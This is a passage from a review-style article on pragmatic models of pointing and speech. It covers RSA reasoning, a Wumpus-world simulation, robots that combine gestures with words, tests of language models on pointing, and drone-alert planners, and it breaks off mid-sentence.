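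Jiang and colleagues call this Smithian helping, after Adam Smith's view that people who sympathise with someone imagine themselves in that person's situation but keep their own judgement. As an example, they cite an experiment in which most children gave another child fruit snacks when that child wanted chocolate but would be sick after eating it.

Suppose a hunter is about to shoot upwards because he is 90% sure that his prey is above him. A hit earns 100 points and a miss loses 100, so he expects the shot to earn 80. His guide knows that the prey is to his right, so she values the same shot at −100. If pointing would make him shoot to the right, the utility of pointing is 100 − (−100), or 200. Pointing would have no utility if he were already going to shoot to the right.

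### The Wumpus hunt

Jiang and colleagues tested the model in a small version of the Wumpus world, a classic exercise in artificial intelligence. A monster, the Wumpus, sits in one of three places, and a hunter with a single arrow has to work out which. He can visit three tiles. He smells a stench with probability 0.85 on a tile near the Wumpus and 0.15 elsewhere. He loses points for each step. A guide can see everything, but her only choice is whether to point at a stench he has already smelled.

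After moving up one tile and smelling a stench, the hunter still can't tell where the Wumpus is. If "near" means the next tile, there is a 46% chance that it is above him, a 46% chance that it is to his right, and an 8% chance that it is in the third place. Shooting up or right would lose him about 8 points on average.

The simulations compared three hunters. One ignored the guide. Another treated her pointing as a second observation of the same stench. The third interpreted it pragmatically, by inferring where the Wumpus would have to be for her pointing to help him. Each hunter played 100 games at each step cost of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 points.

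The pragmatic hunter earned the most on average. The type of hunter had a significant effect on reward (F(2, 1485) = 9.602, p < .001), and the pragmatic hunter earned significantly more than the hunter with the doubled observation (p = .009 after correction for multiple tests). Jiang and colleagues don't report a separate test against the hunter who ignored the guide. The effect is small, since the type of hunter explains only about 1.3% of the variation in reward, as calculated from the F value. Significance also means less in a simulation than in an experiment with people, because researchers can make any real difference significant by running enough games.

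The doubled observation rules out the explanation that pointing helps merely by adding more evidence of the same kind. In the example above, a second copy of the stench would change the probabilities to 49%, 49% and 2%, leaving the hunter as undecided as before between the two likely places. A guide who points in one case and not in the other can break the tie because she knows where the Wumpus is, but the doubled observation contains none of that knowledge. A hunter who had learned a fixed code, such as "pointing means shoot to the right", might do as well without reasoning about the guide. Adding such a hunter to the comparison would show how much the pragmatic reasoning contributes.

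Jiang and colleagues also claim that the benefit of pointing disappears when the cost per step is very high or very low. The reasoning is plausible. At a cost of 9 the hunter shoots in a hurry regardless of what he has smelled, and at a cost of 1 he can gather evidence for himself. They base the claim on finding no significant difference between types of hunter at either extreme (p = .796 at a cost of 9 and p = .850 at a cost of 1).

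The lack of a significant effect at the extreme step costs doesn't show that the effect is smaller there. The relevant test is the interaction between hunter and step cost, which was not significant (F(8, 1485) = 1.035, p = .407). Each separate test used only a fifth of the games, so even if the benefit were equally large at every step cost, the average F would be about 2.7, below the 3.0 needed for significance. The F values at the two extremes were much lower (0.228 and 0.163), which suggests the predicted pattern but doesn't establish it. More simulated games would settle the question, but solving a POMDP repeatedly inside the pragmatic reasoning takes a lot of computation.

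### Informing the listener or improving the outcome

The basic RSA speaker aims to make the listener believe the truth, while Jiang and colleagues' guide aims to help the hunter do well. In a reference game these aims coincide. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) simulated such a game with speakers who aimed to inform the listener, to get the listener to take the single best action, or to raise the listener's expected reward. All three kinds of speaker chose the same messages with the same probabilities, because only one object carried a reward and knowing the truth meant knowing which object to pick.

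The speaker who raises expected reward has essentially the same utility as Jiang and colleagues' guide. The guide's utility also subtracts the value of the receiver's earlier belief, but this value is the same for every message, so it cancels out of the softmax.

To separate the aims, Sumers and colleagues gave each of nine objects a value based on its colour and shape. For example, green added 2 points, blue subtracted 2 and a circle added 1. The listener had to choose one of three objects, and the speaker could send one message, true or false, about the value of one feature. Some speakers chose a message with the listener's immediate choice in mind, and others considered all nine objects at once. The table gives averages over all 84 possible sets of three.

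| Speaker's aim | Objects considered | True messages | Listener takes the best object | Reward in the immediate choice | Reward across all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Not relevant | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Best action | Three | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Expected reward | Three | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| Best action | All nine | 44% | 57% | – | 0.75 |
| Expected reward | All nine | 53% | 63% | – | 0.95 |

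The informing speaker never lied, but she often told the listener something he couldn't use, such as the value of green when nothing green was on offer. The other speakers more than doubled his reward in the immediate choice, mostly by exaggerating, but their exaggerations misled him in other choices. Both of these speakers became more truthful and more useful when they considered all nine objects. When Sumers and colleagues also made the speakers perfectly rational, the one who maximised expected reward always told the truth.

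Maeda and colleagues' building task resembles the reference game, since each block has one correct position. An Instructor who wants the block placed correctly also wants the Builder to know where it goes, so the task can't easily show which of these aims people have. The two utilities still give different weight to small improvements, because one uses the logarithm of the Builder's probability of success and the other uses the probability itself. With the fitted reliabilities, that probability would be 0.17 if the Instructor pointed and said "here", 0.46 with the full phrase alone, and 0.58 with the full phrase and pointing. Adding pointing to the full phrase is worth about a quarter as much as the step from 0.17 to 0.46 by the logarithm, but about two-fifths as much by the plain probability. Redundant gestures are therefore relatively more useful to an Instructor whose aim is correct placement.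 Researchers could separate the aims more clearly by making some errors more serious than others, such as a misplaced block at the base of a tower.

A later pointing game with human participants does distinguish between them. In *A relevance model of human sparse communication in cooperation*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to help a simulated player cross a grid of 25 squares. The player earned 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 1 point for each step and 100 for each of three hidden monsters it met. The helper could see the monsters but reveal only one. In their model, the helper chooses the monster whose disclosure most improves the player's expected score.

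In this game, an informing speaker would reveal each of the three monsters a third of the time, because each gives the player the same amount of information. There are 1,771 ways to place three monsters on the 23 available squares, and revealing any one monster leaves 231. But people revealed a monster away from all the shortest routes in only 3.9% of trials, although every map had at least one. In the seven maps where one monster mattered much more than the others, they chose it 81% of the time.

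This is good evidence that people consider what the listener will do, but weaker evidence that they do the full calculation. Some maps contained two monsters, A and B, where every shortest route through A also passed through B. Revealing only A would do little good, because the player would still run into B. People chose B, the more useful monster, in 80% of these trials and A in 17%. But they could have made the same choice by picking the monster that blocked the largest number of shortest routes, and one participant described that strategy.

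Unlike the Wumpus hunter, the player in this game also did not have to work out what a signal meant, because a highlighted square always marked a monster. In a second experiment, people played with help from a program. They scored higher when it used the model (54.6 points) than when it revealed the monster nearest the start (42.9 points). Neither experiment tested whether people interpret an ambiguous pointing gesture by asking how it could help them.

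### How much people care about truth

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments in which truth and helpfulness could conflict, reported in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*. They found that people weigh one against the other and give neither absolute priority. If people cared only about outcomes, they should be willing to say false things that help.

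Linglib's *Signaling Bandits* sets out their model and the fitted values. The experiments were about gathering mushrooms whose value depended on colour and texture. "Spots are +2" could be false, because spots were worth only 1, and still lead the listener to the best mushroom on offer. The speaker's utility is

U = λ · U_R + (1 − λ) · U_T − C

where U_R measures how much the message helps the listener's choice, and U_T is 1 for a true message and −1 for a false one. The weight λ (lambda) is 0 for a speaker who cares only about truth and 1 for one who cares only about helping. If U_R is the listener's expected reward in points, a speaker prefers a false message once it earns him at least 2(1 − λ)/λ points more than the true alternative.

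| Participants | λ when choosing freely among 30 messages | Points needed to justify a false message | λ when judging given messages | Points needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased towards truth | 0.35 | 3.7 | 0.15 | 11.3 |
| Unbiased | 0.55 | 1.6 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Biased towards relevance | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.2 |

Even the unbiased participants gave some weight to truth for its own sake, unlike the guide in the Wumpus hunt. That weight also changed with the instructions and between the two experiments, so researchers can't measure it once and apply it to a new task.

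The pointing games leave this part of the question open because the helpers couldn't lie. The guide could point only at a stench that the hunter had smelled, and the helper in the later game could reveal only a real monster. One participant regretted this, saying that pointing to an empty square would sometimes have worked better. An Instructor at a real table can point somewhere other than the target. People watching from the side tend to think the target of a pointing gesture is higher than it is, so an Instructor who cared only about the outcome would aim a little below it.

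## Machines that follow spoken and gestured instructions

A robot that hears "bring me that cup" and sees someone point can combine the words and the gesture as two clues to the same object. It can also reason like a pragmatic listener, calculating which object would most likely have led the person to choose this message over the others available. Two systems from 2026 that accept speech with pointing only combine the clues. A system from 2024 does something close to pragmatic reasoning, but the evidence it uses alongside words is how people move about as they work, not their gestures.

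### Combining two clues

In *LEGS-POMDP*, He, Tellex and Liu (2026) built a robot that searches for an object someone has asked for using speech and gesture. Like the Wumpus hunter, it plans with a POMDP, so it keeps a probability for every place the object might be. It can move, look or declare that it has found the object, and it earns a reward only for a correct declaration.

To interpret a pointing gesture, the robot draws lines to the person's wrist from the eye, the shoulder and the elbow. The average of the three becomes the axis of a cone, and each location receives the score

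P(gesture | location) = exp(−θ² ÷ 2σ²)

where θ is the angle between the axis and the line from the wrist to that location, and σ sets the width of the cone. With σ at 15°, for example, a location 15° off the axis scores 0.61 and one 45° off scores 0.01.

For the words, a language model or similar component rates how well each candidate matches the description, from 0 to 1. The robot converts this match κ (kappa) into a score between a low value ε₋ and a high value ε₊:

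P(words | location) = ε₋ + (ε₊ − ε₋) · κ

If the match is all or nothing and the two values are 1 − *x* and *x*, this is the graded meaning that Degen and colleagues use. The camera supplies a third score, which is highest for objects near the centre of its view and at a suitable distance. The robot adds the logarithms of the three scores, each with its own weight:

ln P(all evidence | location) = w_v · ln P(vision | location) + w_g · ln P(gesture | location) + w_l · ln P(words | location)

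When every weight is 1, this multiplies the channels' scores, as the literal Builder does. A weight of one half replaces a channel's score with its square root, which weakens that channel's influence.

These equations leave out what else the person could have said. Suppose that a red cup and two blue cups stand close together, and someone says "this one" while pointing at the whole group. The robot gives each cup a probability of 1/3. But "the red one" would have identified the red cup, while "the blue one" would have left two candidates. If the speaker can choose among these three phrases at equal cost and with the same gesture, the RSA equations lower the probability of the red cup to 0.24 at α = 1 and to 0.04 at α = 4.

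He and colleagues tested the robot in simulated grids of up to 20 by 20 squares, with obstacles and distracting objects.

| Input | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 162 |
| Gesture | 0.62 | 123 |
| Language | 0.71 | 96 |
| Both | 0.89 | 77 |
| Wrong gesture | 0.17 | 91 |
| Wrong language | 0.09 | 96 |
| Conflicting speech and gesture | 0.02 | 59 |

Adding gesture clearly helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers ran 10 trials per condition, apparently in each of five environments. With 50 trials, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 13 percentage points for language alone and 9 for language and gesture combined, although the published margins are narrower. The simulated gestures also seem to have followed the same cone that the robot used to interpret them.

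Real pointing is messier, and on a set of 4,221 recorded instructions the cone missed the true direction by 14.4° on average, or about 26 cm at a distance of one metre. It was still more accurate than any single line. The line from eye to wrist had the largest error, 24.4°, even though people tend to line up the fingertip with the eye and the target. The wrist may be a poor substitute for the fingertip.

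Multiplying the scores treats words and gesture as independent once the target is fixed, which He and colleagues list as a limitation. Someone who says "that one" is relying on the gesture and may point more carefully than someone who says "the red cup on the left". A robot could account for this by using a narrower cone after "that one". Reducing σ from 20° to 10° would lower the score of an object 20° off the axis from 0.61 to 0.14.

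### When speech and gesture disagree

The success rate with conflicting input was only 0.02, but this is hard to interpret because He and colleagues don't explain how they made the channels conflict. If one channel had still indicated the target, it would probably have helped, yet the robot did worse than with a wrong gesture or wrong language. Perhaps both channels were wrong in different ways. It is also unclear whether the wrong gestures came with correct words or with none.

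The robot took fewer steps with conflicting input than with correct input, though not less time, so it may have become confident about the wrong object instead of searching further. The gesture equation could produce this because its score has no lower limit. Suppose σ is 15° and the words favour the right cup by nine to one, but the person's arm points straight at another cup 60° away. The gesture favours the wrong cup by about 3,000 to one, so words and gesture together give the right cup a probability of only 0.3%.

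The robot could prevent this by allowing a 5% chance that the arm movement had nothing to do with the target. The gesture could then favour the wrong cup by at most 20 to one, and the right cup would keep a probability of 31%. The robot would be unsure, as it should be after contradictory instructions. This allowance is already a very simple model of the speaker, since it concerns why the arm moved.

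He and colleagues tested much less on a real robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot with an arm. They set out five objects, including three identical red cups, and had the robot look ten times without moving. The entropy of the robot's beliefs fell by 61% with both language and gesture, 41% with gesture, 34% with language and 30% with vision alone. Language helped little because it matched all three cups equally well.

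Lower entropy means that the robot was more certain, but not necessarily right, since a robot misled by a wrong gesture would also become more certain. The researchers also showed the robot completing a search, but they report no success rate for real searches.

### Asking when in doubt

*MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) adds the option of asking a question. Its robot also multiplies a score for the pointing gesture by a score for the words, but it calculates both differently. The pointing score is based on the positions of the person's eye and fingertip, and allows for errors of about 2.5° in the target's direction and 4% in its distance. For a target two metres from the eye, that is roughly 9 cm sideways and 8 cm in depth. For the words, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol looks at the scene, lists the objects or areas that the instruction might refer to, and gives each a confidence.

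The robot then compares acting now with asking one yes-or-no question. If it acts, its expected reward is the value of success, R, times the probability *b* of its favourite candidate. A question divides the candidates into two groups, and after a truthful answer the robot acts on the best candidate in the remaining group. The value of asking therefore simplifies to

R × (highest *b* in the "yes" group + highest *b* in the "no" group) − cost of asking

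One of the two groups contains the favourite, so the benefit of the question is R times the highest probability in the other group. In one task, the robot asked a question to separate the two leading bottles, which had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41. The robot drops the unlikely candidates and rescales these to 0.57 and 0.43. Separating the two bottles raises the chance of success from 0.57 to 1, so the question is worth asking if its penalty is less than 43% of the value of success.

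Lu and colleagues tested target identification on 100 real scenes. They then gave a wheeled humanoid robot eight tasks, three times each, and counted how often it produced a successful plan.

| Evidence used | Right target (100 scenes) | Successful plans (24 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Language and scene | 46 | 11 |
| Pointing | 51 | 10 |
| Both | 83 | 20 |
| Both, with a question allowed | Not tested | 22 |

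The gain from combining the channels is large in both tests. It would be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers included many scenes where the words, the gesture or both were ambiguous. The details of the pointing model matter less. When the researchers replaced that model with a simple measure of distance from the line of pointing, accuracy fell only from 83% to 76%.

The evidence that asking questions helps is much weaker. Asking them added two successes in 24 runs, which could easily be chance, especially since the runs repeat the same eight tasks.

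The question rule also offers limited protection when speech and gesture conflict. If someone says "the red cup" but points at a blue one, the language model may leave the blue cup off its list, and no gesture can then add it back. The robot also never asks about a property the instruction has already mentioned, so it can't check whether the person meant red. If both cups are on the list, it could still ask whether the cup is on the left.

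The robot must assess its own uncertainty to decide to ask, but it doesn't need to model why the person chose these words. Like He and colleagues, Lu and colleagues assume that the gesture depends only on the target.

When people instruct a machine, they leave out more than the target. In *Reference-Based Manipulation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 12 people arranged objects in virtual reality by speech and gesture while a hidden operator carried out their instructions. Only 24% of the operations that referred to something in the scene were fully explicit. In 30%, people didn't say what they were referring to and usually pointed at it. In 26%, they left the amount vague, as in "move it closer", and corrected the result afterwards. In the remaining 20%, it was unclear whose left or right they meant, and they expected the system to judge by the way they were facing. Pointing therefore mainly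 shows which object a person means, and a listener needs other evidence to work out the amount and direction.

### Inferring the plan behind the words

The 2024 system, CLIPS, starts from a model of the person. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes an assistant that assumes the person has a goal, has worked out a plan for both of them, and sometimes puts part of that plan into words. The assistant works backwards from the words and the person's actions to the goal:

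P(goal | words, actions) ∝ P(goal) · P(words | plan for goal) · ∏ P(action | plan for goal)

The symbol ∏ denotes the product of the probabilities of the person's actions so far. Each probability comes from a softmax choice, in which an action is more probable the lower the pair's cost of reaching the goal afterwards.

To calculate the probability of the words, the assistant simulates the plan for each goal a few steps ahead and keeps only the important actions, such as handing over a key. It then lists the short commands that could summarise some of these actions. A language model estimates how probable the person's words are as a phrasing of each command.

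The forerunner of CLIPS, *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), gives an example in which a person wants one of four gems. The green one is within reach, the red one is nearest a red door, and the yellow and blue ones are nearest a blue door. The person says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" and later steps towards the blue gem. This table uses invented probabilities for the words and the step.

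| Goal | Prior | Words, given the goal | After the words | Step, given the goal | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Red | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Yellow | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| Blue | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

The speaker never mentions a gem, but the listener can rule out the green one because someone who wanted it would have had no reason to ask about a door.

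The assistant then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals. Here it should unlock the blue door, even though it isn't sure which gem the person wants, because both likely gems are behind that door.

CLIPS doesn't use the assistant's own actions as evidence. If it did, an assistant that had so far stood still might infer from this that the plan didn't require its help, and continue to stand still. Ying and colleagues didn't have this problem because their model observes the partners from outside, so it can use the actions of both as evidence.

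Their observer's judgements correlated with those of human observers at 0.97 when both received the instruction. The instruction mainly made people's judgements faster. At the start, people gave the true goal a probability of 0.51 with the instruction and 0.23 without it. After they had watched the actions, the figures were 0.94 and 0.92.

The CLIPS researchers compared their assistant with several simpler ones on 30 problems in this game of doors, keys and gems. The language-only and action-only versions use the same model of the person, but each ignores one kind of evidence. The literal assistants carry out the instruction without considering the person's goal or actions. One picks any object that fits the words, and the other picks the most efficient of these. In the table, precision is the share of the assistant's chosen forms of help that were right, and recall is the share of the right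 forms of help that it chose.

| Listener | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Language-only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Action-only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Literal, efficient | – | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Literal, any match | – | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Neither the efficient literal assistant nor the language-only version uses the person's actions, so the difference between them comes from modelling the person's plan. In this game, modelling the plan added 25 percentage points of precision and 29 of recall. Using the person's actions as well added less, a further 7 points of precision and 14 of recall.

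The pattern was different in 25 problems set in a simulated household, where the person might be laying a table or preparing ingredients. Modelling the person's plan raised recall from 0.70 to 0.96 but lowered precision from 0.64 to 0.59. Also using the person's actions as evidence raised precision to 0.87. A request such as "Can you get the plates?" fits many meals, so the assistant had to watch the person to find out which one they were preparing.

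Both sets of results probably overstate how well CLIPS would work in practice. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, and a simulated partner followed the kind of joint plan that the assistant assumed. Real people may have a poor plan for their assistant, or none at all.

The speaker in CLIPS is also simpler than an RSA speaker. She mentions a random selection of the important actions without comparing how well different selections would inform the listener. She is more like the speaker in Franke and Degen's reference games who picks a true message at random. Much of the gain over the literal assistants may come from knowing which goals are possible and completing the rest of the plan, rather than from reasoning about the choice of words.

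The second source of evidence in CLIPS is practical action, such as walking towards a door, not gesture. Pointing doesn't bring anyone closer to a gem, so the softmax rule for actions would count it as wasted time. To include gestures, the model would need another term for the probability of a gesture given the plan, and the researchers didn't test one.

### What newer language models do with pointing and unstated goals

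The CLIPS study also tested GPT-4V, an early language model that could interpret images. It gave the true goal a probability of only 0.29, compared with 0.25 for random guessing among four gems. This result is now mainly of historical interest.

A test from April 2026 comes closer to speech with pointing. In *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) showed models images from the viewpoint of a smart-glasses wearer whose hand is pointing at something, and asked written questions such as what "this" is. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash scored about 62%, and GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5 mini about 59%. People scored 96%, and random guessing scored 30% on the questions with fixed answers.

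The errors are more informative than the scores because newer models have since come out. The most common mistakes were choosing an object right next to the finger and ignoring the gesture to choose something conspicuous. On the real photographs, Gemini 3 Pro scored 73% whether the question used "the object I am pointing at" or only "this". Training on simulated images raised the score of one open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, from 61% to 78%, so a shortage of examples explains at least part of the difficulty.

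These questions test whether a model can follow the line of a finger, but not whether it can work out why someone pointed. In *CEMIR vs. FISER*, Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case, in which the model receives a full text description of the scene and has to infer an unstated goal. In each episode, a person performs some household actions and then makes a vague request, such as "hand me the dusty one".

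FISER has the language model first infer the person's goal and then decide what to do. CEMIR has other models turn each of the person's actions into a short narrative and a realistic picture, and adds these to the text. On 400 episodes, GPT-5 succeeded 28.7% of the time with FISER and 29.1% with CEMIR. The difference was not significant for any of the four models tested. For GPT-5, its 95% confidence interval ran from −1.3 to 2.3 percentage points, which rules out a large average benefit from CEMIR.

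Success depended far more on how much the model had to infer than on the method. GPT-5 succeeded in over 80% of episodes when the request was literal, about 18% when it had to infer the goal from earlier actions, and 7% to 8% when it also had to consider how people phrase requests.

This comparison doesn't measure the value of a second channel, because the pictures came from the text and so contained no new evidence about what the person wanted. A real gesture would contain new evidence, because the person produces it with the target in mind. The comparison also doesn't measure the value of modelling the speaker, because it has no version of FISER without the step that infers the goal. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues report that FISER had earlier beaten less structured methods on the same kind of task, which suggests that the step helps.

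### Which gain each comparison measures

| Comparison | Second source of evidence | What changes between the versions |
|---|---|---|
| LEGS-POMDP, both channels or one | Gesture | The evidence |
| MIGU, both channels or one | Gesture | The evidence |
| CLIPS, with or without the person's actions | Practical action | The evidence |
| CLIPS, language-only or literal | None | The model of the speaker |
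| CEMIR or FISER | Pictures made from the text | How the model processes the same information |
| Jiang and colleagues, pragmatic hunter or doubled observation | Pointing | The model of the speaker |

All the evidence on speech with pointing concerns the gain from adding a second channel. That gain is well supported, since it appears in both simulated searches and real scenes. Neither of the two robots has a version that also accounts for what else the person could have said or done, so we can't tell from their results whether this would help further.

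The Wumpus hunt by Jiang and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the speaker model for gestures, because the pragmatic hunter outperformed the hunter with the doubled observation. But the experiment had no speech, and the simulated guide decided when to point using the same equations that the pragmatic hunter used to interpret the pointing. A human guide would depart from those equations, which could shrink or eliminate the pragmatic hunter's advantage.

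None of these studies therefore separates the two gains for gestures that accompany speech. A study could separate them by giving two listeners the same recorded words and gestures from real people and having only one listener consider the messages that the speaker didn't choose.

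## Machines that choose what to tell people

A machine that gives instructions has to predict what a person will take them to mean, as the pragmatic speaker does in RSA.

### Trying out instructions on a simulated follower

Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, used this method for instructions several sentences long. They trained one set of neural networks to describe actions in words and another to carry out such descriptions. For each step, the describing networks propose 20 candidate sentences. The following networks then estimate how likely each sentence is to produce the intended actions, and the program picks the sentence with the highest

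P(actions | words)^λ × P(words | actions)^(1 − λ)

The first factor comes from the simulated follower and the second from the describing networks, which give higher probability to sentences like those people write. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives the RSA utility, with a cost of (1 − λ)/λ times the surprisal of the words. The cost of a sentence therefore depends on how unusual it is as a description of the actions, not just on its length.

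In one example, the describing networks alone produced "walk forward four times", which fails if the follower starts facing the wrong way. The full program also mentioned the intersection with the bare concrete hall. Suppose the describing networks give the short version a probability of 0.30 and the long one 0.10, while the follower gives them 0.40 and 0.90. At λ = 0.5 the short version scores higher, 0.35 to 0.30, but at λ = 0.8 the long one does, 0.58 to 0.38.

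Fried and colleagues then had people follow the instructions in four simulated settings. Each setting had 50 sets of instructions, and three people followed each set. The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended in the right state.

| Task | Describing networks alone | With simulated follower | Instructions written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking a route | 62.8 | 75.2 | 73.2 |
| Mixing coloured liquids | 29.3 | 75.3 | 83.3 |
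| Moving figures in a scene | 31.3 | 69.3 | 78.0 |
| Rearranging shapes | 60.0 | 88.0 | 66.0 |

The simulated follower helps even when the total number of networks stays the same. Fried and colleagues kept the total at ten and raised accuracy by 11 to 44 percentage points by replacing some of the describing networks with following ones. The gains might be larger with a better choice of λ. The researchers set it to maximise overlap with human-written instructions, but then found that this overlap was a poor predictor of whether people could follow the generated instructions.

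### Alerts that use up time

Nothing in those settings changed while people read, so a longer instruction did little harm. But an assistant that warns someone about several simultaneous problems can't mention the second until it has finished describing the first. In *Planning Ahead with RSA*, Das, Duff and colleagues (2026) designed a planner for this situation. Its user monitors four drones with six readings each, such as battery level and wind speed, and any of the 24 readings can become critical. "Drone 4 battery level is low" takes three time steps to say, "battery low" takes two and a beep takes one.

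The planner has no separate cost term, because a long alert already costs the time in which it could have said something else. It predicts the user's interpretation with the usual equation for L1. The speaker in this equation picks at random among the alerts that fit a reading, and the prior is how strongly the user already expects trouble there. The resulting probability determines how much attention *a* the user pays to each reading, between 0 and 1. The user's belief in the reading's true value then becomes

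new belief = a + (1 − a) × old belief

The planner adds up these beliefs over all the critical readings and time steps, and picks the sequence of alerts with the highest total.

Suppose drone 3's battery is low, and attention to a battery equals the probability L1 assigns to it. A user whose briefing mentioned this battery gives it a 0.60 chance of being low and each of the other three a 0.05 chance. A user without the briefing gives each of the four a 0.05 chance. The message "Battery low" fits all four batteries equally well, so L1 only rescales these probabilities to sum to 1.

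| User | Old belief | Attention after "battery low" | New belief | Further gain from naming the drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefed | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Not briefed | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

For the briefed user, the planner does better by spending the extra time step on another problem. In one simulated scene, four readings became critical in quick succession, and the user expected the first two. A simpler version of the model, which chose each alert without looking ahead or considering what this user knew, described two problems in full. The planner signalled the expected ones with a beep and the word "altitude", then had time to describe an unexpected one in full. Its total was 12.29, compared with 9.65 for the simpler version. The planner also sometimes warned about a reading before it became critical, so that a beep would be enough later.

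Across 800 simulated scenes, looking ahead and modelling the user's knowledge each improved the total, and doing both improved it most. Modelling the user's knowledge helped most when users already knew about most of the problems. However, the planner had advance information about which readings would become critical and access to what the simulated users believed.

### The planner with real users

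Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested the planner with 114 people in *Must AI Spell It Out?*. Each person watched 20 scenes of about 17 seconds and clicked on readings as they became critical. Nothing on the screen changed colour or flashed, so people had to spot the critical readings themselves or rely on spoken alerts. The planner chose the alerts for 58 people. The other 56 heard alerts from a baseline system that named each problem in full, in order of appearance, until it ran out of speaking time and could only beep. A briefing before each scene covered either 75% or 30% of the coming problems.

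| | Planner | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems detected, all scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% | 7.3 points (p = .003) |
| Problems detected, few briefed | 86.0% | 74.5% | 11.5 points (p < .001) |
| Problems detected, most briefed | 85.7% | 82.4% | 3.3 points (p = .17) |
| Scenes where people rated the assistant helpful | 92.9% | 83.8% | 9.1 points (d = 0.52) |

Over a session with about 68 problems, the planner helped a typical person catch five more. It also made people faster by an average of 548 milliseconds when the briefing covered few problems (d = −0.45). When the briefing covered most of them, the average gain was only 47 milliseconds, which could easily be chance. People didn't find the task more demanding with the planner, but they also didn't remember the scenes any better afterwards, which would matter if they had to hand over to a colleague.

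The planner therefore helped most when people knew least, whereas the simulations had predicted the largest gain for those who knew most. But the simulations measured the benefit of modelling the user's knowledge, while the baseline in the human experiment also could not look ahead. People who had been thoroughly briefed could also manage well without help, which left less room for improvement.

The timing of the alerts probably explains much of the gain. The baseline always ran out of speaking time before the late problems in a scene appeared, so it announced none of them, while the planner announced 83%. People caught about 90% of these problems with the planner and 47% with the baseline. Late problems made up less than a tenth of the total, but by these figures they account for about half of the planner's advantage. A simple rule that saved some speaking time for later might have achieved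 this part of the gain without modelling what people knew. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't isolate the effect of short wording, because the planner also differed in what it mentioned and when.

### Whether people fill in what a machine leaves out

People understood the planner's short alerts. Their first click afterwards was correct 93% of the time, although the words alone would have led them to the right reading only 29% of the time. The short alerts took 1.1 seconds less to deliver than full ones. People took 0.6 seconds longer after the alert ended to work out the missing part, so they reached the right reading about half a second sooner overall.

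The 29% is too low a standard of comparison because people could see the screen. Someone who hears "battery low" can check four numbers and find the low one without remembering the briefing. Das and colleagues accounted for the number displayed and still found that people had 58% higher odds of clicking a reading first if they had expected it to become critical. This effect of prior knowledge is much smaller than the gap between 29% and 93%.

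Using prior knowledge is also easier than drawing the inferences in reference games. The planner could have named any of the four batteries in full, so its choice of "battery low" doesn't favour one over another. A literal listener with the same expectations would reach the same conclusion, so the test doesn't show whether people considered what else the assistant could have said.

One experiment suggests that people may infer less from a sender's choice of message when they think the sender is a machine. In *Capable but not cooperative?*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024) told 40 people that the messages in a reference game came from ChatGPT. The trials worked like the simple ones in Franke and Degen's game. For example, if the sender can say "circle" but not "square", then "red" suggests a red square rather than a red circle. The table compares the results with those of an earlier experiment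 in which people believed that the sender was an adult or a four-year-old.

| Supposed sender | Average points out of 100 for the object the inference favours |
|---|---|
| Adult | 70.8 |
| ChatGPT | 60.4 |
| Four-year-old | 56.8 |

Yet when the researchers later explained the reasoning and asked participants how likely ChatGPT was to be capable of it, the average answer was 4.05 out of 5. Mayn and colleagues suggest that people may think ChatGPT could choose the most helpful message without believing that it would. Alternatively, some participants may not have seen the inference until the researchers explained it.

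Low trust in the sender can't explain the whole result. In a simple trial, the square should get 67 points even if the sender picks true messages at random. An average of 60 means that some people ignored the sender's options, and half of them said they had guessed. Perhaps they saw less reason to make the effort for a machine. The comparison also has weaknesses, since the people in the three groups took part in different experiments and the ChatGPT group had little experience with it. People who now use such systems every day might respond differently.

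The drone study also presented the assistant as a partner that had received the same briefing, whereas Mayn and colleagues told participants only that ChatGPT had generated the messages. They cite another experiment in which people considered a computer's viewpoint less than a human's, until the researchers described the computer as a collaborator with a shared goal. A machine that relies on people to fill gaps in its messages may therefore need to make clear that it is working with them.

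### Robot arms that point

A robot that says "put that there" has to point at both an object and a place. In *That and There*, Alikhani, Khalid and colleagues (2020) showed people animations of a robot arm doing this, followed by a picture of a possible result. Viewers made more than 7,000 judgements of whether the result was correct, incorrect or ambiguous. When the robot pointed at a lone mug, most people accepted it as the target even if the gesture was quite inaccurate. They were much stricter about where the mug should go.

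Alikhani and colleagues explain this with a single rule. Let D be the set of things or places that the gesture could mean, and θ the distance from the point the robot indicates to the nearest of them. People then accept every candidate *x* in D for which

distance to x ≤ θ + ε

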